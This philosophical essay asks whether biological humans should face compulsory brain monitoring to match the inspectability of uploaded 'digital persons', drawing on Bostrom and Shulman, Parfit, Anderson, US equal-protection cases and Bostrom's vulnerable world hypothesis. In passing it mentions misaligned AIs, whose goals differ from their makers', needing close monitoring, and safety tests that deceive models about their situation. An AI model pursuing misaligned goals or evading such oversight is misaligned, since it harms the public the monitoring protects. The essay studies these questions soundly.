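# Compulsory Brain Monitoring of Biological Humans to Match the Oversight of Digital Persons

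## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Suppose that a woman called Ruth has her brain scanned in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it. The copy remembers Ruth's life and goes back to her job. Her brother Daniel keeps his biological brain. An inspector with access to the data centre where Ruth now runs can examine everything in the machine's memory and, with good enough tools, work out what she is thinking. No inspector can do that to Daniel, so other people can learn of his grudges and plans only from what he says and does.

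Compulsory brain monitoring is one way to close the gap between Daniel and Ruth. Governments would require everyone with a biological brain to use neurotechnology (devices that measure or change brain activity), so that an overseer could learn roughly as much about Daniel as about Ruth. One argument for it is equality between the siblings. Another is preventing catastrophe. If a single person could some day kill millions, a state might want to know about the intention before the act. Nobody like Ruth exists yet, and the proposal has to draw on writing about digital minds, global catastrophe and brain data that was mostly meant to answer other questions.

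### Why anyone would inspect a digital mind

A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and has the moral status of a person, so its interests matter for its own sake, as a human being's do. The clearest case is an uploaded human such as Ruth. Engineers would produce her by whole brain emulation, which Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes as an attempt to achieve software intelligence by copying the function of biological nervous systems. This changes the mind's substrate, the physical material it runs on, from neurons to chips. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and could amount to survival for the person copied, much as a patient survives a coma.

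Bostrom and Shulman also give several reasons for looking inside such minds. Their paper is a long list of short claims, which they put forward "very tentatively". They say they want feedback and are not ready to endorse the claims officially.

One concern is that someone could create, imprison, copy, mistreat or kill a digital person inside a private computer without anyone outside seeing it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may need something like child protective services for digital minds. Pirating software can also amount to kidnapping when the software is a person.

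A digital mind could also be the offender, in a way that has no close human parallel. It could commit mind crime, which is harm to conscious beings that it creates within its own thought. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a digital actor who, like a human one, may be content while playing a character in pain. If the actor does this by building an internal model of the character, and the model itself suffers, there is a victim even if the actor feels no discomfort. Because such harm would occur entirely within private thought, they conclude that protective rules may need to monitor and restrict what goes on there.

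AIs with criminal intentions, or misaligned ones (whose goals differ from what their makers wanted), might also be highly dangerous to everyone else during some phases of the transition to advanced AI, so Bostrom and Shulman think society may need to watch them closely. They think it may also need oversight for more ordinary purposes, such as enforcing minimum wage and worker safety laws if most citizens and most of the economy move inside computers. More generally, they claim that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers.

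These arguments only partly justify monitoring Ruth's own thoughts. An inspector checking that nobody is tormenting her doesn't need to know her political opinions. The worry about mind crime applies to minds that can build other minds, and a faithful copy of Ruth's brain can presumably imagine people no more vividly than Daniel can, unless somebody upgrades her. The worry about dangerous AIs applies only to some AIs in some periods. A society that is able to govern hardware also need not constantly read the thoughts of everyone running on it. But the power to do so exists. Anyone who can audit the machine, for whatever reason, can audit Ruth, and only rules prevent this, whereas Daniel's skull physically protects his brain.

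Even the power is less certain than the story of the siblings suggests. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide in the digital realm. A complete dump of the machine's memory would be a perfect recording of Ruth's brain activity, but somebody would still have to interpret it. Her overseers would have one large advantage, though, because they could run a second copy of her and experiment on it.

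A forum reply, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, complains that the list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it adapted the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that spirit no longer fits. This criticism is somewhat persuasive when applied to the "private thought" of an AI built quite differently from a brain, but it has little relevance to Ruth, because her mind is human.

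AI research already faces a conflict like the one between oversight and the interests of a digital mind. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) recounts an argument, from Long, Sebo and Sims and from Bradley and Saad, that safety researchers often recommend practices that would be ethically fraught if AI models have interests. For instance, many standard safety tests work by deceiving the model about its situation.

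### Three responses to the inequality

A society with both Ruth and Daniel in it has three options. It can keep the inequality and inspect her but not him. It can lower the surveillance of digital persons to the level biological humans face. Or it can raise the surveillance of biological humans to the level digital persons face, which is the policy of compulsory brain monitoring.

Keeping the inequality isn't obviously bigotry. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings can have the same moral status without it being right to treat them the same in every respect. They give the example that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction than otherwise similar biological minds, because digital minds are so easy to copy. Someone could similarly argue that digital minds need inspectors because other people can secretly imprison them, and that biological minds don't.

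Relaxing inspection gives Ruth the privacy Daniel has, but inspectors then miss whatever they would have found. If they were looking for mistreated copies on a private server, digital persons are the ones who lose protection. Whether they can have both privacy and protection largely depends on whether an inspector can look for one thing without learning everything else. Bostrom and Shulman sketch one approach, a digital inspector that discards its memories after reporting.

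Calling the extension of monitoring "levelling up" is misleading because it makes the proposal sound generous. Levelling up wages raises the pay of the worse-paid worker. Extending surveillance gives Ruth nothing, because her inspectors read her exactly as before, and it takes privacy away from Daniel. Privacy is the good that the siblings had unequal shares of, so the proposal faces the levelling-down objection, which holds that equality gained by making some people worse off and nobody better off is no improvement in any respect. A defender has to find a benefit somewhere else, perhaps in how the siblings stand towards each other or in safety.

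### Reading a brain and changing one

Mental privacy is control over whether others can learn what one thinks, feels or intends. Cognitive liberty is the claimed right to control one's own mind, free of forced reading or alteration. The two overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, treats mental privacy as a right against exposure and cognitive liberty as a right primarily against interference, such as manipulation. *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of legal reforms, describes cognitive liberty as including the choice to use or refuse neurotechnology.

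On Ienca's account, a compulsory headset that only monitors the brain mainly violates mental privacy. On the wider account, Daniel loses some cognitive liberty as soon as the law forbids him to take it off, even if it never picks up anything of interest.

It also matters whether the device records, decodes or alters brain activity. Recording means collecting signals, such as electrical activity or changes in blood flow. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, points out that these data don't directly reveal any mental state; on their surface they are bodily measurements, like heart rate or blood pressure. Neural decoding infers words, images, intentions or mental states from the recording, using patterns researchers have found in earlier data. Altering means changing the brain's activity with electromagnetic, optical, sonic or other techniques, which Chandler calls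 "writing to" the brain. *Neurorights in the Constitution* similarly distinguishes imaging, which takes a passive snapshot, from neuromodulation, which intervenes.

To inspect Daniel's thoughts as Ruth's are inspected, the state would have to record and decode his brain activity, but it wouldn't have to alter it. Even if the state may read Daniel's mind, it doesn't follow that it may correct what it finds there.

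### Five choices that define the policy

"Monitoring everyone's brain" could mean many policies, some far harsher than others. To judge the proposal, one has to know whom the state monitors, what the device reads, whether it reads continuously or only on suspicion, who sees the results, and what happens after an alert.

A forum post, *What If We Could Monitor Human Intent?*, makes all five choices for an imaginary system a century or two from now. The system continuously scans politicians, chief executives, judges and military commanders, and periodically checks local leaders and business owners. The general public's devices stay in a "passive mode" until an intention crosses a threshold for violence, abuse or large-scale fraud. The devices store and share only summaries of intent, not raw thoughts. An AI reviews each alert and notifies the authorities if intervention seems warranted. People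 can look up and contest the flags against them.

In the passive mode, a device can notice that an intention has crossed a threshold only if it is already reading intentions, so the public would be read continuously too. The threshold determines only when someone else is told. Reading on suspicion is an alternative only if the suspicion comes from outside the device, such as from a witness or an unusual purchase. The ranking by power also looks fragile. One commenter expected powerful people to scan everyone else and never submit to scanning themselves, with job applicants having to "consent".

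Ienca distinguishes decoding what someone is thinking, feeling or intending at the moment from statistically inferring their traits, risks and dispositions. A classifier could mark Daniel as a likely depressive, and an employer or insurer could act on that, without anyone decoding his thoughts. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a government foresight body, mentions a narrower use, predicting fatigue in drivers to prevent accidents, and names policing and worker surveillance among the more ethically fraught possibilities.

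The same five questions apply to Ruth. "Equal to Ruth" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how far inspectors may read her thoughts. A society that read her thoughts only on a judge's order could not cite equality as a reason to read Daniel's all day.

A weak and a strong version of the proposal mark out the range:

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the state monitors | Every adult with a biological brain must accept a device | Everyone with a biological brain must, children included |
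| What the device reads | Signs of a present intention to cause mass harm | Whatever the technology can decode, plus traits and risks |
| When it reads | Only after a court finds grounds for suspicion in outside evidence | Continuously |
| Who sees the results | The investigators in that case and the court | A permanent monitoring agency, with software sorting the feed |
| What follows from an alert | Further inquiry; brain data alone never justify detention | Detention or other restraint, if need be on the reading alone |

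Neither version alters anyone's brain. The weak version fits a world where inspectors also need a warrant to examine Ruth, and the strong version fits one where they have standing access to her. The weak version would still require every adult to have a device, so a later government could get much of the way to the strong version by changing the rules on when to switch it on.

### Who defends it

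No author is known to defend the whole proposal in either version, but different writers support different parts of it. Bostrom and Shulman argue for monitoring hardware. They mention reading humans only in an aside, where they predict, but do not recommend, that organisations will eventually have highly aligned agents because someone can shape and check what motivates their AIs, or even their human members with the help of biotechnology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones but no brain sensor, and he does not judge whether such surveillance would be good on balance. The forum post on intent says explicitly that the system should not be built now.

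*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) comes closest to this proposal. It describes the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors all the mental states of every human person. When someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine changes that person's mind within nanoseconds, and the person never notices. It does not prevent petty larceny or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think that only preventing something worse can justify it. They defend the machine against the charge that it is horrific, and they suggest that an elected assembly could review its workings.

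But Persson and Savulescu don't think the God Machine is likely in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to test whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea can be rationally justified. Their argument doesn't involve digital persons, and the machine goes beyond even the strong version, since it alters minds as well as reading them. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism they were answering, replied in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not just happening to do no evil. His objection applies to the machine's interventions, but much less to a device that only reads minds, since Daniel could still decide to commit the crime.

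## Does equal treatment require monitoring everyone?

The God Machine exists to stop murders, and its defenders could argue for it in a world without a single digital person. The equality argument starts from the gap between Ruth and Daniel. Most people would probably feel that something is unfair about it. Getting from that feeling to a headset for Daniel takes several steps:

1. Two beings whose minds work alike and whose experiences are alike, and who differ only in substrate, have the same moral status.
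2. Ruth and Daniel are two such beings.
3. So Ruth and Daniel have the same moral status.
4. A state must give people with the same moral status the same protection against inspection of their thoughts.
5. The state inspects Ruth's thoughts and will continue to do so.
6. So the state must inspect Daniel's thoughts to the same extent.

Only the first step has a known source. It paraphrases what Bostrom and Shulman call the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which applies to two beings who function alike and experience the same things, so that their only difference is "the substrate of their implementation". Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) gave an early version and compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. In the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman present the principle mainly as a way to stop digital minds from becoming an abused caste, and they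 acknowledge that a society may have to limit how it applies to reach a settlement most people can accept. They don't go on to steps 2 to 6.

### Where the argument breaks

Strictly speaking, Ruth and Daniel don't meet the condition, because no two siblings have the same conscious experience. The principle applies to Ruth and the biological woman she would otherwise have been. Extending it to Daniel requires the further premise that he and this woman have the same moral status. That premise is easy to grant, because it is just the ordinary belief that human beings have equal worth.

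Consciousness is a harder problem. Schwitzgebel's *New Paper in Draft* introduces his and Jeremy Pober's argument that conscious experience can arise in many kinds of physical material. Critics including Block and Seth have stressed that humanlike consciousness might require our specific biology. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that this criticism is too narrow to cover beings whose experience is very different from ours, such as aliens. That may be right, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because the principle applies to her only if her experience is humanlike. If it isn't, she might still have equal status for another reason, because Bostrom and Shulman give a sufficient condition for equal status and don't claim that it is necessary.

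Suppose the siblings do have equal status. The step from there to equal protection is much weaker. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the more modest premise that if one entity deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. A similar rule for inspection would require the state to justify treating Ruth and Daniel differently, but would leave open whether it can.

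The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which I expect a defender to pass over quickly. Without it, the argument shows at most that the state must inspect both siblings or neither. Inspecting Ruth is a policy the state could change. A government that wrongly jails the members of one religion can't put things right by jailing everyone else.

Suppose instead that the state has a good reason to inspect Ruth. If the reason also applies to Daniel, it already counts in favour of inspecting him, and equality adds little beyond a demand for consistency. If it applies only to people who run on computers, the siblings differ in a relevant way. If the state has no good reason to inspect Ruth, it should stop. So the equality argument does little to justify monitoring everyone without a separate case for reading biological minds.

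### What equal status leaves open

Bostrom and Shulman give several grounds for treating beings of equal status differently. The beings may have different interests, as when a doctor gives a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she will benefit from it for longer. People can also have special obligations to their family or to someone they have made a promise to. There may also be overriding practical reasons, such as limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies of a mind to remove the incentive to make more.

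The clearest practical difference between Ruth and Daniel is that Ruth can be copied. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production. To enforce a limit on copies, an inspector has to know how many Ruths there are, where they run and who made them. The inspector can learn this from a register and a hardware audit, without reading any Ruth's thoughts.

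Copying might justify reading Ruth's mind in one situation. If she applied for permission to run a million copies of herself, her intentions would matter far more than Daniel's, and a regulator could reasonably want to examine them first. But Ruth could avoid the examination by not applying. This doesn't justify inspecting Ruth if she doesn't want to copy herself, let alone inspecting Daniel.

Equal exposure is hard to define when people think at different speeds. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If Ruth ran a thousand times faster than Daniel, she would live through about 2.7 years during each of his days. A judge who took a week over a warrant would give her nineteen years to finish whatever she was planning, so her case may call for faster procedures. But a week of continuous inspection would expose nineteen years of her thoughts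 and only a week of his. A law that inspected both siblings for the same number of hours would treat them very unequally in subjective time, which is probably the measure that matters more to Ruth.

If an upgrade gave Ruth the ability to commit mind crime, inspectors would have a reason to check for victims that they don't have with Daniel. That reason would depend on her ability, not her substrate, so it would apply equally to a biological human whose brain implant gave him the same ability, but not to a digital person who lacked it.

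A legislature could write rules about copying, speed or hosting other minds without mentioning whether a mind is biological or digital, and these would affect almost no biological humans. Such rules deserve some suspicion, because a hostile legislature could pick an ability that only the disfavoured group has. The inspection they require should fit the danger they address. A limit on copies, for example, would justify counting copies but not reading every digital person's political opinions.

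Even if the difference in treatment is justified, Ruth may be owed compensation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, especially if society can pay it after intense safety measures are no longer needed. Ruth isn't misaligned, so her claim is presumably stronger. Compensating her would acknowledge that she bears a burden for everyone else's benefit, without burdening Daniel.

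### Who gains when Daniel loses his privacy

Some egalitarians would still see a point in burdening Daniel. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, usually justice, and they object to how an inequality came about. A deontic egalitarian might not object to Daniel's skull, which is a natural advantage, but could object to the law that sends inspectors only to Ruth.

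The levelling-down objection applies to the telic view, which holds that inequality is in itself bad. In one of Parfit's examples, this view implies that removing the eyes of the sighted would make things better in one way, even if nobody gave the eyes to the blind. Parfit contrasts this with an imaginary world where everyone has a twin and one twin in each pair is always blind. He is inclined to think it would be justified to transplant one eye from each sighted baby to its sibling, because the blind twin would then be able to see. Compulsory monitoring resembles the first example because it would take privacy from biological humans without giving any to digital persons.

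The numbers make this plainer. Suppose there are 10 million digital persons, all inspected, and 8 billion biological humans, none of them monitored. Counting only direct changes in mental privacy, the options look like this:

| Policy | People inspectors can read | People who gain privacy | People who lose privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the inequality | 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Relax inspection to the human level | 0 | 10 million | 0 |
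| Extend monitoring to everyone | 8.01 billion | 0 | 8 billion |

Extending monitoring to biological humans closes the gap by taking privacy from 800 of them for every digital person, without giving any digital person more. Ruth could even lose a little privacy, because inspectors could find out what Daniel has noticed about her and never told her. She would also lose the help of people who could plan a campaign against the inspectors without their knowledge.

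Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't justify the policy. Parfit describes an alternative to egalitarianism on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. But monitoring biological humans gives Ruth no more privacy, so there is no privacy benefit to weight. A defender could claim that she benefits in some other way, perhaps by no longer feeling singled out. If we simply add up gains and losses, the average benefit to each digital person would then have to be more than 800 times the average loss to each biological human for the policy to do more good than harm. That ratio would fall if digital persons became far more numerous, as they might because they are easy to copy, but the defender would still have to identify the benefit.

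Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, thinks the objection rests on what he calls the Slogan, the claim that one situation can't be worse (or better) than another if it is worse (or better) for no one. He rejects the Slogan, partly because many people think a world where mass murderers fare better than saints is less just than one where the saints do better, and this judgment can't be reduced to what is good or bad for particular individuals. If justice can make an outcome better in this impersonal way, equality might too.

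Temkin accepts the implication that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, because it lacks the unfairness. He adds that we shouldn't blind everyone, since equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because we can reject a moral theory for making implausible claims about what counts in favour of an outcome, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

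I find it hard to say whether Parfit or Temkin is right, but the proposal fails on both views. If Parfit is right, there is nothing good about Daniel's loss of privacy in itself. If Temkin is right, the loss is good in one respect, but this has to be weighed against 8 billion people's losses, and relaxing inspection would achieve the same equality without them. A deontic egalitarian can reject the proposal more simply because, as Parfit points out, they can believe that the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down to theirs.

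It might also matter whether Ruth chose her situation. Temkin objects to inequalities that people neither deserve nor choose, and Ruth may remember signing a form that mentioned inspection, while someone who woke up as a pirated copy signed nothing. But Ruth's consent counts for less if her alternative was dying of an illness that an upload would survive. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that a free choice within a set of options doesn't justify the set of options.

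### Being marked as inferior

Anderson's main complaint is that many egalitarians judge equality by comparing how much of some good each person has. On her relational view, equality is about how people relate to each other, and two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other could accept. She argues that egalitarian movements historically fought hierarchies in which some kinds of people counted as superior to others.

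On this view, the table above may leave out what bothers Ruth. The law treats her as the kind of person officials can't trust unobserved, while her brother gets the benefit of the doubt. She could be rich and admired and still have this complaint. Under the old law of coverture, a woman who married into wealth could be held in higher esteem than workers and yet be powerless in relation to her husband, according to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council.

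This also gives a defender of monitoring a better reply to the levelling-down objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) reports that some relational egalitarians think equal relations have value apart from their effects on anyone. In its example, carers talk to an older person as if she were a child, which would be wrong even if she didn't recognise the disrespect and it had no effect on her. Similarly, the law might wrong Ruth by singling her out for inspections that she never notices. Extending monitoring would end the singling out, so it might remove a wrong without improving anyone's welfare.

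Compulsory monitoring would probably not remove the other things that make inequality objectionable. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) defends Non-Intrinsic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad because of how it affects people's relations. It stigmatises those at the bottom, allows some people to dominate others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and undermines fraternal feeling. Compulsory monitoring might reduce the stigma on Ruth, but it would also give a monitoring agency power over 8 billion more people, who would all have a reason to defer to it. And Daniel may not feel any more fraternal towards digital persons if he has to wear a headset because of them.

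The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that two people who dominate or dehumanise each other treat each other the same but don't have an egalitarian relation, though it notes that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees. The point seems right about Ruth and Daniel. After the extension they would be equal to each other, but both would stand below whoever reads the results. If the inspectors are exempt, society will have replaced a hierarchy based on substrate with one between inspectors and the people they monitor.

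Anderson's own account also points towards relaxing inspection. She argues that citizens need private spaces because many relationships work only when people can protect them from scrutiny, and she describes having only public places to live in as profound unfreedom. She wants to guarantee people enough of each important good to stand as equals in society, which for many goods doesn't require equal amounts. By that test, Ruth should have enough privacy to speak, organise and form friendships as a citizen, and Daniel's headset wouldn't give her any more privacy.

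Anderson imagines the letters that a State Equality Board would have to send with its compensation cheques, telling citizens that they are being paid because they are untalented or ugly. A letter sent with Daniel's headset would be just as awkward, because it would have to explain that the government still considers people like his sister too dangerous to leave unmonitored, and that it will now monitor him so that she doesn't feel singled out.

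### Making the majority share the burden

The case for extending monitoring is stronger if Ruth would benefit from it. In the example, digital persons are about one person in 800, so politicians can ignore them with little risk even if they can all vote. If the same inspections applied to Daniel and everyone like him, careless or abusive inspectors would anger nearly the whole electorate. Voters might then insist on strict limits, which would also protect Ruth's privacy.

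Justice Robert Jackson gave a classic statement of this idea in a case about advertisements on trucks. The Railway Express Agency sold space on the sides of its vehicles to customers such as Camel Cigarettes and the Ringling Brothers Circus (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Railway Express Agency v. People of State of New York*). A New York City ordinance prohibited this but made an exception for advertisements connected with the vehicle owner's own business, and the company challenged the distinction as a violation of equal protection (Robert H. Jackson Center, *Concurring opinion, Railway Express Agency, Inc. v. New York*).

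Jackson argued in his 1949 concurring opinion that there is no better practical protection against arbitrary government than making officials impose on everyone the rules they want to impose on a minority. If officials can single out a few people to burden, they avoid the political punishment they would face for burdening many. He added that when a court strikes down a law for unequal treatment, the government can still address the problem but must regulate more broadly.

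Jackson nevertheless voted to uphold the ordinance, because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and selling advertising space to others. So even the best-known judicial defence of general rules allows for relevant differences, and the differences between Ruth and Daniel are much larger than those between two trucks.

Some evidence suggests that sharing a burden lightens it. After complaints about airport body scanners, many of them from ordinary voters, the United States Congress passed a law in 2012 requiring the scanners to show a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. The Transportation Security Administration removed a model that couldn't comply, but airports kept scanning passengers. When a majority shares a burden, it may make the burden more tolerable without ending it, and this can make the burden last longer.

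The mechanism also works only if the majority feels the same burden as the minority. Under the weak version of the proposal, where a reading needs a court's approval, most voters would never experience one. They might campaign for a more comfortable headset and pay little attention to what counts as grounds for suspicion. Even with continuous reading, people with conventional opinions would have less to fear than dissidents. And if inspectors can read a computer's memory more accurately than a brain, voters will judge the policy by a milder version than the one Ruth experiences.

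The strong version has a worse problem. Voters punish a government by organising against it, and an agency that continuously reads intentions could identify opponents before they first meet. The advertising ban in Jackson's trucking case didn't raise this problem, because it didn't help officials find out who planned to vote against them.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin proposes a different way to keep watchers in check. His principle of reciprocal transparency is that people who can watch others should themselves be open to view. He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin prefers the second. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual disclosure doesn't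 help much when one side already has far more power. If a police officer demands your identification, for example, seeing his in return doesn't give you as much power as he has.

Extending monitoring to Daniel isn't reciprocal in Brin's sense, because the inspectors are the ones watching Ruth, and she still can't see what they do. Reciprocity would require that she, or someone acting for her, could find out what the inspectors looked at, why, and what they did with the results. Publishing the inspectors' decisions and giving her access to the logs would partly meet this requirement. Schneier's objection still applies if she can't act on what she finds, so she would also need a court or an elected body that could discipline the inspectors.

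The argument from shared burdens is the most promising egalitarian argument because it offers Ruth a real benefit. But that benefit comes from voters having a stake in the rules, and a common legal standard for searching any mind might give them some of that stake without monitoring everyone's brain.

### What courts do with an unequal rule

When a law gives a benefit to one group and unconstitutionally denies it to another, a court can level up by extending the benefit to the excluded group or level down by withdrawing it from everyone. Daniel's benefit is freedom from inspection, so levelling up would mean relaxing the inspection of Ruth, and levelling down would mean monitoring Daniel. American courts have had to make this kind of choice, and their cases show how judges reason about it, though they can't settle what the law would be for digital persons.

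In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a retired postal worker, Robert Mathews, challenged a temporary exception to a rule that reduced some people's Social Security benefits. Men qualified only if they had depended on their wives for at least half their support, while women didn't have to show dependence. Congress had also provided that if a court struck down the exception, nobody would get it, so Mathews couldn't gain money by winning. The Supreme Court held that he could sue anyway, because discrimination can itself injure people by marking them as inferior, and because a court can cure unequal treatment by withdrawing a benefit as well as by extending it. The Court then ruled against him on the merits, accepting the exception as a way to protect people who had planned their retirement around the earlier rules.

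The decision partly supports both sides. The Court recognised an injury separate from any loss of money, like the one relational egalitarians describe. It also accepted that making others worse off can be a legally adequate remedy. However, the Court has said that the proper course is ordinarily to extend the benefit to those denied it.

*Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) is a rare case where the Court levelled down. It concerned children born abroad to unmarried parents, only one of whom was an American citizen. A citizen mother could pass on her citizenship if she had lived in the United States for one year before the birth. A citizen father needed a much longer period, which Luis Ramón Morales-Santana's father had missed by twenty days. The Court found the difference unconstitutional, but instead of giving fathers the shorter period, it ruled that the longer one should apply to mothers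 too in future, unless Congress decided otherwise. Morales-Santana therefore didn't get citizenship from the ruling.

The Court reasoned that the longer period was Congress's general rule and the shorter one an exception, and concluded that Congress would rather lose the exception than let it replace the rule. The same approach would probably favour Ruth. In a society that inspects 10 million people and leaves 8 billion alone, privacy looks like the general rule and inspection like the exception. A court could end the unequal treatment by striking out the exception. To level down, it would have to order the government to build a monitoring system for the whole population, which is very different from removing a clause from a statute. A court could reach the opposite conclusion about what the legislature wanted if lawmakers had already committed to universal monitoring.

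A legislature has more freedom than a court and may choose to level down for bad reasons. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court narrowly allowed a Mississippi city to close its public swimming pools after courts had ordered it to desegregate them. The majority saw no denial of equal protection because black and white residents alike had lost the pools. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the closure expressed an official view that black people were unfit to swim with whites.

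Deborah Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, criticises the assumption that levelling down always satisfies a right to equality. She argues that we have to look at what the response means for the people who complained, because a government can take a benefit away from everyone and still show contempt for the group it didn't want to share with. If Ruth asks for the privacy her brother Daniel has, and the government starts monitoring him instead of giving her any, she has reason to think that it still doesn't regard her as his equal.

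## Does preventing catastrophe require monitoring thoughts?

If the state monitored Daniel because he might be dangerous, its reason wouldn't depend on how it treats his sister. The best-known argument of this kind is Bostrom's, which starts from the vulnerable world hypothesis. He considers what would happen if technology let ordinary people cause mass destruction. His argument concerns watching what people do, and he doesn't address whether it also supports reading their thoughts.

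### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. If someone did, people couldn't un-invent it.

Bostrom's main example is a world with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard might persuade the American government to ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists who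 lost their jobs would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but shards of glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

The hypothesis generalises from this example. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

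The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world is now. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

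### Which dangers surveillance could stop

Civilization could be vulnerable in four ways, and watching citizens would help with some much more than others:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching citizens help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will very probably cause it | Easy nukes | Yes |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive | Unclear, and it might make things worse |
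| 2b | Very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Usually not essential, because the state can penalise polluters afterwards |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, because nobody intends harm |

Monitoring Daniel does nothing to stop a president who is tempted to launch missiles. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens, so more control at home could increase this danger. Reading the president's mind might help, but a government that won't give up its missiles is unlikely to let a rival monitor its leader's thoughts.

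The safety argument therefore rests mainly on Type 1. Whether a danger is of this type depends on both how easy and how destructive an attack is. A single bulky bomb of a few kilotons that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape. A pathogen that took the same team a year to make would qualify if one release could kill billions.

Bostrom thinks other countermeasures can reduce some Type-1 dangers but don't solve the problem in general. Governments can censor a discovery, but someone else can make it again. They can restrict access to plutonium, but not to a material as common as glass. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Stopping all technological progress would be so harmful that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

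He also estimates that making people kinder, so that the apocalyptic residual halved, would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether it would take one destructive person or thousands to devastate civilization with a new technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving a number reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number of attackers required could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, halving the residual would prevent devastation in about 0.3/6, or 5 per cent, of cases. With a range of three orders of magnitude, it would do so in 10 per cent.

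Monitoring that stopped half of the attackers would have the same effect as halving their number, which would make civilization only slightly safer. That is one reason to demand, as Bostrom does, that preventive policing be extremely reliable.

He illustrates such policing with the High-tech Panopticon, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has microphones and multidirectional cameras, and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If they detect suspicious activity, they send the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings.

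People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI programs and human overseers watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use it. He does not judge whether such surveillance would be desirable overall, and says almost nothing about its possible downsides, partly because they are already well known.

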